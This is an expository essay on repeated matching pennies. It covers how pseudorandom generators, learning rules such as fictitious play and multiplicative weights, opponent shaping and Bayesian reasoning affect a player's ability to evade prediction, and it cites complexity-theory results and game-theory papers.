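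Suppose both players must run in polynomial time, meaning that their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The evader can try a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random input, the seed, into a long sequence that no polynomial-time test can tell apart from coin tosses, except with an advantage too small to matter. The sequence isn't random, since anyone with the seed can reproduce it, and a predictor that had the seed would win every round. The evader is safe only if the seed stays secret and nobody can work it out in time.

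Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator passes every such test if and only if no polynomial-time program can guess its next bit noticeably more than half the time. Guessing the next bit is also the predictor's task in matching pennies, and the game illustrates one half of the argument. If a fast predictor made a noticeable profit against the generator, it would have to win some round noticeably more than half the time. One could then test an unknown sequence by playing it against this predictor and checking who wins that round. Coin tosses would lose it half the time and the generator's output noticeably more often, so the generator would fail a test that, by definition, it passes.

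Whether pseudorandom generators exist depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. More exactly, if someone picks an input at random and reveals only the output, any polynomial-time attempt to find an input that gives this output must succeed with a probability that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², and every other fixed power of 1/n. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because an ordinary computer can find the product quickly but seems unable to recover the primes from it. Johan Håstad and three colleagues showed in 1999 that one-way functions, if they exist, can be turned into generators that stretch n<sup>δ</sup> random bits into n, for any δ above zero. With δ = 1/2, a million rounds would take a thousand random bits, but the theorem only covers sufficiently large n, and a million may not be large enough.

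Budinich and Fortnow used these results to show that polynomial-time players with n<sup>δ</sup> random bits have approximate equilibria, with an error smaller than any fixed power of 1/n, if and only if one-way functions exist. If one-way functions exist, both players can use generators, and neither can profit noticeably by switching. If they don't, no generator is safe, and each player's sequence has a pattern that lets some fast program predict it. Each player could then profit by running the right program. The game is zero-sum, so they can't both be profiting already, and at least one has a reason to switch.

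An evader with more computing time than the predictor may need even fewer random bits, in proportion to the logarithm of n. If n is 1,000, three times the base-2 logarithm is about 30 bits, which gives about a billion possible seeds. A computer can list that many, so the evader is safe only if the predictor's running time has a fixed limit, such as n², that is too short to check every seed. The result also assumes that some function computable in exponential time cannot be computed by a much smaller circuit, where a circuit is a network of simple logical operations.

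An evader also needs fewer random bits if it values later rounds less. If a penny in each round is worth only 99% of a penny in the round before, the evader can toss a coin for the first 917 rounds and play fixed moves for ever after. Even if the predictor wins every later round, the evader's expected total loss is less than a hundredth of a penny. If one-way functions exist, the evader could also replace most of those tosses with a pseudorandom generator's output, given a long enough game.

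### Whether one-way functions exist

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, differs from NP, the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Checking whether an input produces a given output of a one-way function is easy, so if P equalled NP, finding such an input would be easy too, and the function would not be one-way. But a proof that P differs from NP would not by itself show that one-way functions exist. P could differ from NP because a few instances of some problem are hard, whereas a one-way function must be hard to reverse on nearly every randomly chosen input.

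P versus NP was still open in December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow wrote that he believes P and NP differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he sees no good approach to that. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was less sure about the timing. Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that researchers had treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s, and he would not rule out a proof that P ≠ NP within days. Even that proof would leave open whether one-way functions exist.

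A month earlier, OpenAI had refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a formula built from clauses of three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for this problem needs time that grows like 2<sup>cn</sup> for some c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n), whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Fortnow, who wrote the 2011 analysis of matching pennies with Budinich, explained the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The algorithm does not improve on known algorithms for many other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A comparable speed-up for all of NP would require a far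 faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

The theorems about matching pennies don't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they still hold. One-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time attacks, and the new algorithm's running time grows faster than any polynomial. The algorithm can also count solutions, which the majority method requires, but it is of limited help to the predictor because turning the evader's program into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for roughly every step of the program. The formula may then have so many more variables than the evader has random bits that trying every seed would be quicker. The algorithm also doesn't refute the further assumption about circuits. 3-SAT can no longer serve as the hard function which that assumption requires, but another function computable in exponential time might.

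The refutation gives some reason to be less confident about hardness conjectures in general. Because of it, Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the algebraic result. For someone choosing a generator, failures of particular candidates matter more. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm, discovered by an AI at Anthropic, that solves two problems about highly structured lattices. Cryptographers had based new encryption standards on these problems. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, only slightly slower than polynomial, but it requires a quantum computer and is impractical for now. The corresponding problems on lattices without the special structure apparently remain hard. An evader whose generator relied on the structured problems would have less protection than it thought, even if one-way functions exist.

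### Why patterns are hard to detect

The predictor in the majority method has the evader's program from the start. A predictor that has seen only the evader's moves must first find out whether they contain a pattern. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) points out that a player can avoid losing on average by tossing a coin, but noticing that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard.

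Checking that heads and tails are equally common would catch an opponent who always shows heads but not one who alternates. Checking pairs of moves would catch the alternation but miss longer patterns. Even checking blocks of every length is not enough. With heads as 0 and tails as 1, an opponent could play the whole numbers in binary: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. In the long run every block of a given length appears equally often, yet anyone who recognises the sequence can predict every move. An opponent might also toss a coin in every second round and alternate in the others. A predictor who spotted this would win half a penny a round on average, as in the example with two bits for four rounds.

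A fair coin is exactly as likely to produce forty alternating moves as any other sequence of forty, so probability alone can't identify such patterns. But a very short program can print them. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore let the predictor look for a description of the opponent's play that is shorter than the play itself. Short descriptions are scarce, so few random sequences have one by accident. For any given way of expanding descriptions into sequences, fewer than one sequence in 128 has a description at least eight bits shorter than itself. If the predictor finds a much shorter description, it can extend it to predict the next moves.

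In principle the predictor can search through all programs. Some never finish, so it runs them in turn, a step at a time, and keeps adding new ones. This search eventually detects any pattern a computer could produce, and Pavlovic and colleagues used it as a test to define randomness. On their definition, a sequence is random if it can occur as equilibrium play against an opponent with this test. The output of a pseudorandom generator fails the test once it is long enough, because the generator and its seed form a short description of it. But the search quickly becomes too long for any real computer, so it poses little threat to an evader with a good generator. More sequences count as random against a predictor with less computing power, because its test is weaker.

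Opponents with small memories are much easier to beat. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and Shannon's penny-matching machine would be one if it made no random choices. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) credits Fortnow and Whang with showing that a player doesn't need a full model of such a machine, just a cycle of moves that keeps matching its choices. More generally, if a prediction method makes only a limited number of mistakes against some class of opponents, however long the game lasts, its average loss per round from those mistakes shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Fifty mistakes would be 5% of a thousand rounds but 0.05% of a hundred thousand.

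Freund and colleagues also showed that no efficient method can learn to predict opponents that compute pseudorandom functions of the recent history of play. For automata that choose their moves partly at random, they gave a polynomial-time method that plays almost as well as possible, provided the player can visit all the automaton's states fairly quickly. If the automaton also moves between its states at random, finding even a nearly optimal strategy can be intractable, even for a player who knows its complete design. That problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

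## A learning player whose opponent knows its learning rule

An evader with unlimited random bits can still lose if the predictor can work out how the evader's probabilities will change. A learning evader adjusts its probabilities in response to the predictor's past moves. A predictor that knows the adjustment rule can choose each move partly for its effect on the evader's next probabilities, and it doesn't need to see how any coin lands.

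### Fictitious play

G. W. Brown proposed one of the oldest learning rules, fictitious play, in 1951. The player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. In matching pennies, the evader shows tails if the predictor has shown heads more often, and heads if the predictor has shown tails more often. If the counts are equal, the evader can toss a fair coin.

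The counts record the predictor's own choices, so a predictor that knows the rule also knows the evader's next move whenever the counts differ. Suppose the counts are equal and the predictor shows heads. It wins that round half the time. Heads now leads by one, so the evader will show tails. The predictor shows tails too, wins for certain, and makes the counts equal again. If it repeats these two moves, it breaks even on average in the first round of each pair and always wins the second, so the evader loses an average of half a penny a round.

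No predictor can do better against an evader who tosses a coin when the counts are tied. The predictor is certain to win a round if it shows the side it has shown less often, but this narrows the gap between the counts by one. The gap widens only when the counts are tied or the predictor deliberately loses, so at most half of the rounds can be certain wins. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) analyses a version in which the evader follows a fixed rule on ties, which lets the predictor win every round.

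Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what the best fixed action would have earned over the same rounds. The alternating predictor shows heads and tails equally often, so an evader who always showed heads would have broken even. Fictitious play therefore has a regret of half a penny a round, however long the game lasts.

### Multiplicative weights and the two-round cycle

Fictitious play loses so much because a change of one in the counts can switch the evader from tossing a coin to showing one side with certainty. Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, changes the probabilities gradually. The evader gives each side a weight of e<sup>ηS</sup>, where S is the total payoff it would have earned by showing that side in every round so far. It then shows each side with a probability proportional to its weight. The positive learning rate η sets how strongly past results count.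 A very small η gives almost a fair coin, and a very large one gives fictitious play.

If the predictor has shown heads k more times than tails, then S is k for tails and −k for heads. The evader's probability of tails exceeds its probability of heads by

(e<sup>ηk</sup> − e<sup>−ηk</sup>) / (e<sup>ηk</sup> + e<sup>−ηk</sup>) = tanh(ηk).

This is also the predictor's expected gain if it shows tails, and its expected loss if it shows heads. When ηk is small, tanh(ηk) is almost equal to ηk.

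*The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Guo and Mu, 2023) gives √(8 ln 2/T) as a common choice of the learning rate η for T rounds. That value suits payoffs between 0 and 1. In matching pennies the payoffs differ by 2, so the rate halves to √(2 ln 2/T), which is about 0.0118 for 10,000 rounds. The table shows what happens when the predictor alternates between heads and tails, a cycle that Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis worked out.

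| Round | Predictor's lead of heads over tails | Evader's probability of tails | Predictor shows | Predictor's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | heads | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5059 | tails | 0.0118 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | heads | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5059 | tails | 0.0118 |

In the first round the evader tosses a fair coin, so the predictor breaks even on average by showing heads, which shifts the evader's weights slightly towards tails. The predictor then shows tails, gains tanh(η) on average, and brings the weights back to equality. Repeating these two moves costs the evader an average of tanh(η)/2 per round, or about 59 pennies over 10,000 rounds. The predictor doesn't need to know η or watch the evader's moves, because alternating heads and tails is profitable at every learning rate.

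Pushing the evader's weights further before collecting doesn't help the predictor. The predictor loses tanh(ηk) when it raises the lead of heads from k to k + 1, and wins tanh(η(k + 1)) when it lowers the lead again. The net gain is largest when k is zero, because tanh flattens as it rises. With η = 0.5, for example, the predictor gains 0.76 of a penny in four rounds by showing heads twice and then tails twice, but 0.92 by alternating.

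Guo and Mu proved that, in a broad class of zero-sum games with two actions each, the best play against Hedge is periodic except for a few rounds at the end. Their formula gives a period of two for matching pennies and a period of five for the game in which escaping with heads pays 2 and escaping with tails pays 1. In each period of five, the predictor shows heads three times and tails twice. In both games the predictor shows each side exactly as often as in equilibrium. Its profit comes entirely from the timing, so an evader who checked only how often the predictor showed heads would not detect the pattern.

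### What a regret bound guarantees

In matching pennies, multiplicative weights with learning rate η guarantees a regret of at most ln 2/η + ηT/2 over T rounds. The tuned rate minimises this bound by making the two terms equal, which gives about 118 pennies for 10,000 rounds.

The bound on regret also limits how much the evader can lose. Whatever the predictor shows, always playing heads and always playing tails would have earned opposite totals, so at least one would have broken even or better. An evader whose regret is at most 118 pennies therefore can't lose more than 118 on average. The bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks as the game gets longer. If the evader tunes η to the length of each game, the alternating predictor can take about 0.13 of a penny a round over 20 rounds and 0.0006 over a million.

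The cycle earns only half of what the bound allows because it exploits only one of the evader's two weaknesses. The term ln 2/η accounts for the loss from learning slowly which side is better, and ηT/2 accounts for the loss from changing probabilities in steps that the predictor can anticipate. To exploit the second weakness fully in matching pennies, the predictor has to keep returning the evader to an even mix, so neither side is better and the evader loses nothing by learning slowly. Assos and colleagues showed that a learner that adjusted its weights continuously would lose nothing in this game, and that adjusting once a round adds at most ηT/2 to the loss, so the 59 pennies are essentially the maximum.

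No learning rule can bring the guaranteed regret much below 80 pennies over 10,000 rounds. Koolen (2011), in *Combining strategies efficiently*, calculated that the smallest regret a rule can guarantee when predicting T two-way outcomes is about √(T/2π) mistakes. That is 40 mistakes over 10,000 rounds, and each costs two pennies at these stakes. The hardest sequence to predict is a series of fair coin tosses. Every evader breaks even on average against it, but after 10,000 tosses one side has usually come up more often by luck, and an evader who had known which side would have earned about 80 pennies. A predictor that tosses a coin therefore causes a lot of regret but makes no profit on average, while the alternating predictor causes less regret but makes a profit equal to all of it.

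### Why an evader would still learn

A fair coin would be safer than any of these learning rules, but Kahn and Mann pointed out that it gains nothing from an opponent's poor play. The table compares the expected totals of several rules over 10,000 rounds.

| Evader's rule | Against the alternating predictor | Against a predictor that always shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.001 | −5 | 9,306 |
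| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.0118 | −59 | 9,941 |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.1 | −498 | 9,993 |
| Fictitious play, coin on ties | −5,000 | 9,999 |

With the tuned rate, the evader risks 59 pennies for a chance to win nearly 10,000. It is guaranteed a profit on average if the predictor shows one side at least 5,059 times in 10,000, because the best fixed side would then have earned more than the evader's maximum regret of about 118 pennies. The evader needs no theory of how the predictor chooses, unlike a Bayesian learner, which starts from a list of hypotheses.

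The slowest learner in the table does badly against opponents whose habits are weak. If the predictor shows heads with probability 51%, independently in each round, always showing tails would earn 200 pennies on average. The evader with η = 0.001 would earn only about 20, while the tuned rate guarantees at least 82.

An evader can be completely safe from a predictor that knows its learning rule only if it gives up any expected profit against a weak one. To profit from a weak predictor, the evader must favour one side after some sequence of play. Until the shortest such sequence is complete, the evader's tosses are fair, so an informed predictor can follow the sequence without any expected loss. If the sequence is completed, the predictor shows the side the evader now favours and makes an expected profit. It keeps this profit on average by showing whichever side the evader favours in each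 later round.

Whether learning is worthwhile depends on the likely opponent. The volunteers and monkeys in the earlier experiments had habits so strong that a learning player could gain many times what it risked over a long game. Flipping a fair coin is better against an opponent who has certainly read the evader's program and intends to exploit it.

### Other learning rules and noisy learners

Multiplicative weights is one of a family of rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Each rule picks the probabilities that maximise what they would have earned so far minus a penalty for leaning too far to one side, and the rules differ in that penalty. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) showed in *No Coin Left Behind* that the weakness to alternating play belongs to the family as a whole, not to one choice of penalty. The informed player alternates between two strategies that average to its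 equilibrium mix. In most large random zero-sum games, this earns an amount proportional to ηT above the value of the game.

An evader might hope to protect itself by learning less exactly. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies this using a penalty kick. The goalkeeper wants to match the kicker's side and learns from the kicker's record, and the kicker knows the learning rule. Here the informed player is the one trying to avoid a match, but the game is otherwise the same. The goalkeeper's running totals contain random errors that the kicker never sees, and the learning rate falls as the game goes on.

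If the errors are new in each round, they don't change how fast the kicker's profit from alternating grows with the length of the game, T. They make the goalkeeper's probabilities vary, but each kick still shifts those probabilities in a predictable direction on average. If the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round, the kicker's total profit grows like √T, as it did against the exact learner with a tuned rate.

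Errors that accumulate can help a goalkeeper whose learning rate falls more slowly than this. They eventually outweigh the kicker's influence, and the goalkeeper ends up strongly favouring a side that the kicker can't foresee. If the rate falls like t<sup>−1/4</sup>, the kicker's profit grows like T<sup>1/2</sup> instead of T<sup>3/4</sup>, so even accumulating errors reduce the goalkeeper's losses without ending them.

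### Low regret when the players have common interests

In a zero-sum game, the predictor wins what the evader loses, so a limit on the evader's regret also limits the predictor's winnings. In other games, a learner with low regret is still guaranteed almost as much as its best fixed action would have earned. But low regret doesn't directly limit the opponent's winnings, and the opponent may have steered play so that even the best fixed action earns little.

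Suppose Alice and Bob play their trust game repeatedly, and Alice uses a low-regret rule to choose between lending and refusing. If Bob's robot shares slightly more than five times in six, lending earns her slightly more than nothing on average, so she learns to lend in nearly every round. Bob then earns almost $33,000 a round. Alice's regret is still low, because refusing would have earned her nothing.

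Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, a player facing any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero can earn nearly the Stackelberg value per round. This value is the most the player could earn by announcing a mixed strategy to which the other player gives the best reply. The player uses a mixed strategy that makes the desired reply slightly better than the alternatives, so the learner can choose anything else in only a small share of the rounds if its average regret is to stay low.

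They also identified three cases in which the learner's opponent can't earn more than this in the long run. The first is a constant-sum game, where the Stackelberg value equals the ordinary value. The second is a learner with only two actions, such as Alice, so Bob can't improve on about $33,000. The third is a learner with low swap regret, meaning that it wouldn't have done much better by replacing every use of one action with another. Low ordinary regret is a weaker requirement because it only considers playing one action throughout. With two actions the requirements are the same, because replacing every heads with tails means always showing tails. Matching pennies falls under both of the first two cases, since it is constant-sum and gives the learner two actions.

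With three or more actions, multiplicative weights can lose this protection. It nearly always chooses the action with the best total so far, so an opponent can build up one action's total and then profit for a long time as the learner keeps choosing that action while its total falls. Deng and colleagues proved that in some games this earns the opponent more than the Stackelberg value per round on average. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite an earlier result on auctions, in which a seller used a buyer's learning rule to take nearly all the gains from trade.

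There are also limits on what an opponent can gain from knowing the learning rule. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a three-player game in which the guarantee of the Stackelberg value fails. Finding the best way to exploit a learner can also be difficult, even for an opponent who knows its rule exactly. Assos and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best result against fictitious play in every game. Their proof concerns short games with many actions, so it is no obstacle in matching pennies.

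### Misreporting to one's own learning agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers people who let software play for them. Each user tells a learning agent how much each outcome is worth, and the agents then play repeatedly with low regret. Users can sometimes do better by misreporting these values, even to their own agents.

For example, in one version of matching pennies, the loser always gets −1. The predictor gets 2 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. The evader gets 3 for escaping with heads and 1 for escaping with tails, so the game is no longer zero-sum. If both users are truthful, the predictor shows heads two times in three and the evader two times in five, and their average payoffs are 1/5 and 1/3.

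If the evader's user reports that escaping with heads is worth only 1, the evader's agent still shows heads two times in five, because its mix must keep the predictor indifferent and so depends on the predictor's payoffs. But the predictor's mix depends on the payoffs reported to the evader's agent, so its chance of showing heads falls to one half. The evader then escapes more often with heads, and the user's true payoff rises from 1/3 to 2/5. If the evader's user is truthful, the predictor's user can similarly raise their own payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 by reporting that matching on heads is worth 1.

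These figures assume that the agents' average behaviour reaches equilibrium. Kolumbus and Nisan tested this for the truthful case by simulating 50,000 rounds with multiplicative weights. The agents' probabilities never settled, but on average the predictor showed heads 66.5% of the time and the evader 40.5%, compared with 66.7% and 40% in equilibrium.

If both users choose their best reports in response to each other, the advantage disappears. In equilibrium they exaggerate or understate their payoffs and end up with 1/5 and 1/3 again. In games of this type, truthful reporting is stable only if the equilibrium stays the same when the two players are switched, as it does in standard matching pennies. In any zero-sum game, an opponent whose agent has low regret and accurate payoffs earns at least close to its own value of the game, so a user who misreports can't earn noticeably more than their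 own value.

### Opponent shaping

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error. The simplest agents treat other players as a fixed part of their surroundings. An agent that uses opponent shaping instead accounts for how its behaviour will change what the others learn. The alternating predictor uses the most basic form of opponent shaping, making one move to shift the evader's weights and another to exploit the shift.

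*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) traces the idea to Foerster and colleagues, who introduced LOLA in 2018. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent will update its policy by a known rule, and adjusts its own policy partly to influence that update. Two LOLA agents playing repeated matching pennies converge to the equilibrium. In 2022 Lu and colleagues presented M-FOS, which doesn't need a formula for the opponent's learning. It treats the whole series of matches as one larger game, in which each move is a choice of policy for the next match, and learns by experience which choices lead the opponent to play in ways that benefit the M-FOS agent.

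Matching pennies is a useful test for such methods because the players cannot both gain by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper may earn more by teaching its opponent to cooperate, but in matching pennies any average payoff above zero is the opponent's loss. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) accordingly used matching pennies, along with the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, to study whether agents built on language models could exploit an opponent, and used other games to study cooperation.

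Shaping methods differ in how much access to the opponent they need. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) compares several of them in repeated matching pennies and other games. M-FOS receives the opponent's policy, or an approximation of it. Reciprocator receives the policy and the opponent's payoffs. Before each update, it also plays the opponent in 2,048 20-round practice matches that don't count towards its score. DUOS, which the paper introduces, uses only its own payoffs and the record of the matches it has played. An evader that keeps its program secret can therefore still face a shaper, but the shaper has to infer from play what M-FOS gets directly.

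### Two networks that learn from each other

A learner can also become harder to predict by playing against another learner. In *Competing neural networks*, Samengo and Zanette had two simple neural networks play matching pennies. Each network multiplied each of the opponent's last N choices by an adjustable weight, added the results, and chose heads or tails based on the sign of the sum. After every round, the loser adjusted its weights to predict the opponent better. Neither network randomised during play.

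Such a network would eventually win every round against an opponent that repeated a pattern shorter than N. When the two networks played each other, their play was close to random. Their sequences had to repeat eventually because the networks had finitely many states, but the average time before repetition grew about fivefold with each extra choice in the networks' memory. With ten choices in memory, the period appeared to exceed 100 million rounds in some test runs.

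The networks' play was hard to predict only for an opponent that had to learn from the record of past moves. A predictor that knew the learning rule and the starting weights could calculate every move and win every round. If an evader instead uses multiplicative weights and makes a new random draw each round, such a predictor can calculate its probabilities but not the results of its draws. This evader loses about 59 pennies in 10,000 rounds, while the network would lose all 10,000.

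## A Bayesian player that cannot model its opponent

A network that never randomises loses every round to a predictor that can calculate its moves, and the same can happen to a much more sophisticated player. A Bayesian evader starts with a prior, a set of hypotheses about the predictor with a probability for each. After every round it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, then makes the move with the highest expected payoff. Decision theorists usually treat this as the model of rational learning, but it never gives the evader a positive reason to randomise.

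### Why a Bayesian evader has no use for a coin

Suppose the evader's hypotheses, taken together, give a probability q that the predictor will show heads next. If the evader shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is −(2p − 1)(2q − 1), as before. The evader treats q as fixed, so the payoff is linear in p. It is therefore highest at p = 0 or p = 1, unless q = 1/2, when every p gives the same payoff. With q = 0.51, for example, the evader expects to earn an average of 0.02 of a penny by always showing tails and nothing by flipping a fair coin.

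Planning ahead does not give the player a reason to randomise. Icard (2019) explains in *Why Be Random?* that a policy which randomises along the way behaves like a deterministic policy picked at random at the start. The best of those deterministic policies does at least as well as picking among them at random.

A Bayesian evader's play is therefore deterministic apart from ties. A predictor that knows the prior and has enough computing power can repeat the evader's calculation and win every round in which q is not exactly one half. It also wins the ties if the evader breaks them by a fixed rule.

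Suppose the evader believes that the predictor tosses a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. After n rounds with h heads, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss is heads (Laplace's rule of succession). This is above one half exactly when heads has come up more often than tails, so the evader makes the same moves as fictitious play and loses to the same alternating predictor.

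### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins shows that the evader's predictions eventually come close to the truth if its prior gives the true behaviour of the environment a positive probability, however small. Economists call this condition on the prior a grain of truth.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses Laplace's rule to illustrate what can happen when a Bayesian predictor cannot model the source of its data. If a coin with a fixed bias produces the sequence, the estimated probability of heads approaches that bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the estimate approaches one half, which is the right average but misses the pattern. If the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate swings between about one third and two thirds forever. At the end of each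 run it favours the side that has just been coming up, so it favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of the next run, however long the runs become.

A predictor that computes the evader's moves is always outside the evader's hypotheses, at least if the evader maximises its payoff one round at a time. Such an evader shows the side that it thinks the predictor is less likely to show, so it expects at least to break even in each round. The predictor shows the same side and wins every time. The evader therefore gave each of the predictor's moves a probability of at most one half, and gave the full sequence of n moves a probability of at most 1/2<sup>n</sup>. If the evader had a hypothesis that predicted the sequence exactly, with a prior probability of one in a million, it would have given the sequence a probability of at least one in a million. But 1/2<sup>20</sup> is already lower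 than that, so the evader had no such hypothesis. The same argument rules out any other positive prior probability.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy gave a more general reason in an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP. An agent cannot contain a perfect model of itself, because it could look up the model's prediction and do the opposite. It therefore cannot perfectly model an opponent that is predicting it, since a complete model of the opponent would include the opponent's model of the agent.

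A learner doesn't always need to simulate something to identify it, as a commenter on Gelb's post pointed out. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all the points are connected to each other or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell which function it is by querying a network in which every point is connected to every other. The first function would return the number of points, and the second would return one. A reply called such cases contrived, and matching pennies is harder because the evader must predict the opponent's next move as well as identify its type.

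Bayesian learners can also pick up some regularities in a world that they cannot fully describe. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, cites a result by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computable sequence. If every second bit of a sequence is 1 and the other bits follow no computable pattern, the method still learns to predict the regular bits. It was an open question whether the method would also learn how often those bits are 1 if they were only usually 1. No computer can run the full method, so the result offers limited reassurance to a real evader.

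### Nachbar's impossibility result

If both players are Bayesian, each is learning about an opponent who is also learning. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that their play eventually approximates a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth about how the game will go. John Nachbar then showed, in 1997 and 2005, that suitable priors are hard to find unless we assume the players coordinated their beliefs in advance.

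Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, explains the result with an example. Each player is certain that the other chooses independently in every round with fixed probabilities, and gives some weight to all such probabilities. Either player could learn to predict any such opponent. But a player who is learning this way will want to change its own play as the evidence comes in, so its best strategy doesn't use fixed probabilities.

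For instance, an evader that always shows heads might face a predictor that also always shows heads. The evader would learn this and want to switch to tails. Even an evader that tosses a fair coin in every round would eventually notice a predictor that favoured heads, and want to stop tossing. Whatever fixed probabilities the evader uses, some opponent on its list would make it want to change them. Nachbar proved that this problem arises generally in games such as matching pennies, where no fixed choice is safe. A set of strategies broad enough to avoid hidden coordination cannot both be learnable and contain the players' own best replies.

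Norman considers this too demanding, because a player only needs to learn the play that results when both sides are trying to do well. In a game where both gain by coordinating, an opponent who always prevents coordination also harms itself, so a rational player can ignore that possibility. This weaker requirement allows Bayesian learning in many coordination games. It doesn't allow it in matching pennies when the players care little about later rounds, because an opponent who always prevents the evader from escaping wins by doing so, and the evader can't ignore that possibility.

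### Two copies of the same agent

In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) simulated a Bayesian agent in matching pennies and four other games. The agent assumed that both players' moves in the previous round determined the probabilities of its opponent's next move. It started with a uniform prior over all opponents of this kind and chose its moves by looking up to eight rounds ahead.

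The Bayesian agent learned to exploit the pattern of an opponent that alternated between heads and tails. Its other opponent was a slower learner that chose among 16 simple strategies and randomised to protect itself. The agent gained a little from this learner at first, but neither had a lasting advantage.

When the agent played a copy of itself, the player who wanted the coins to match won every round. It needed no special skill at prediction, because both copies made the same calculations from the same record and so made the same moves. The losing copy could not work out that it was playing a copy of itself, because its hypotheses covered only opponents that react to the previous round, and the other copy used the whole history. Once Poland and Hutter broke the symmetry between the copies, both learned to alternate. Any small difference in design might have saved the losing copy, but it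 would not stop a predictor that deliberately ran a copy of the loser's program.

### When randomising can be rational after all

Icard accepts the Bayesian argument and asks which of its assumptions fail when randomising seems sensible. He sets aside opponents who learn a player's probabilities before they move, because randomising is obviously useful against them. He finds two good reasons to randomise in the remaining cases.

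One reason a player may be unable to model its opponent is lack of time. A footballer taking a penalty may be unable to sensibly estimate where the goalkeeper will dive. If the best plan the kicker has found so far is to pick a side at random, the kicker should do that, even if more thought would have produced a better, non-random plan.

The other is lack of memory, and it applies even to an agent that can work out the best plan without effort. Suppose an agent must guess whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, but can remember only its current guess. Its best plan without randomising is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. It is right 68% of the time after 100 tosses but only 57% after 200, because even the 99% coin eventually lands tails. If it also switches back to 99% at random after about 3% of later heads, it is right at least 77% of the time from a few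 dozen tosses onwards.

In another of Icard's examples, a driver meets 35 stop signs. Each skipped sign carries a 10% chance of a 20-unit fine. Stopping K times costs 1.1<sup>K</sup>, so each additional stop costs more than the last. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but a driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow it. That driver does better by skipping each sign with probability 0.1, at an expected cost of about 27.4, than by always stopping, which costs 28.1, or never stopping, which costs 70.

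Pigeons seem to randomise for a similar reason. Armando Machado rewarded pigeons for producing every sequence of left and right pecks of a given length equally often. When the length was one, they learned to alternate, and when it was two, they learned to repeat left, left, right, right. When it was three, the shortest repeating pattern that works has eight pecks, and no pigeon found it. Nearly all of them ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from chance.

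Neither reason helps an evader that has plenty of time and memory. Two proposals would help it by changing how it models its opponent.

### Oracles that let players model each other

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed giving both players a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, such as whether a program's probability of showing heads is above a threshold of one half. It must answer yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

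An oracle that can answer at random avoids the paradox of self-prediction. A program could ask the oracle whether it will show heads and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program shows heads exactly half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rules.

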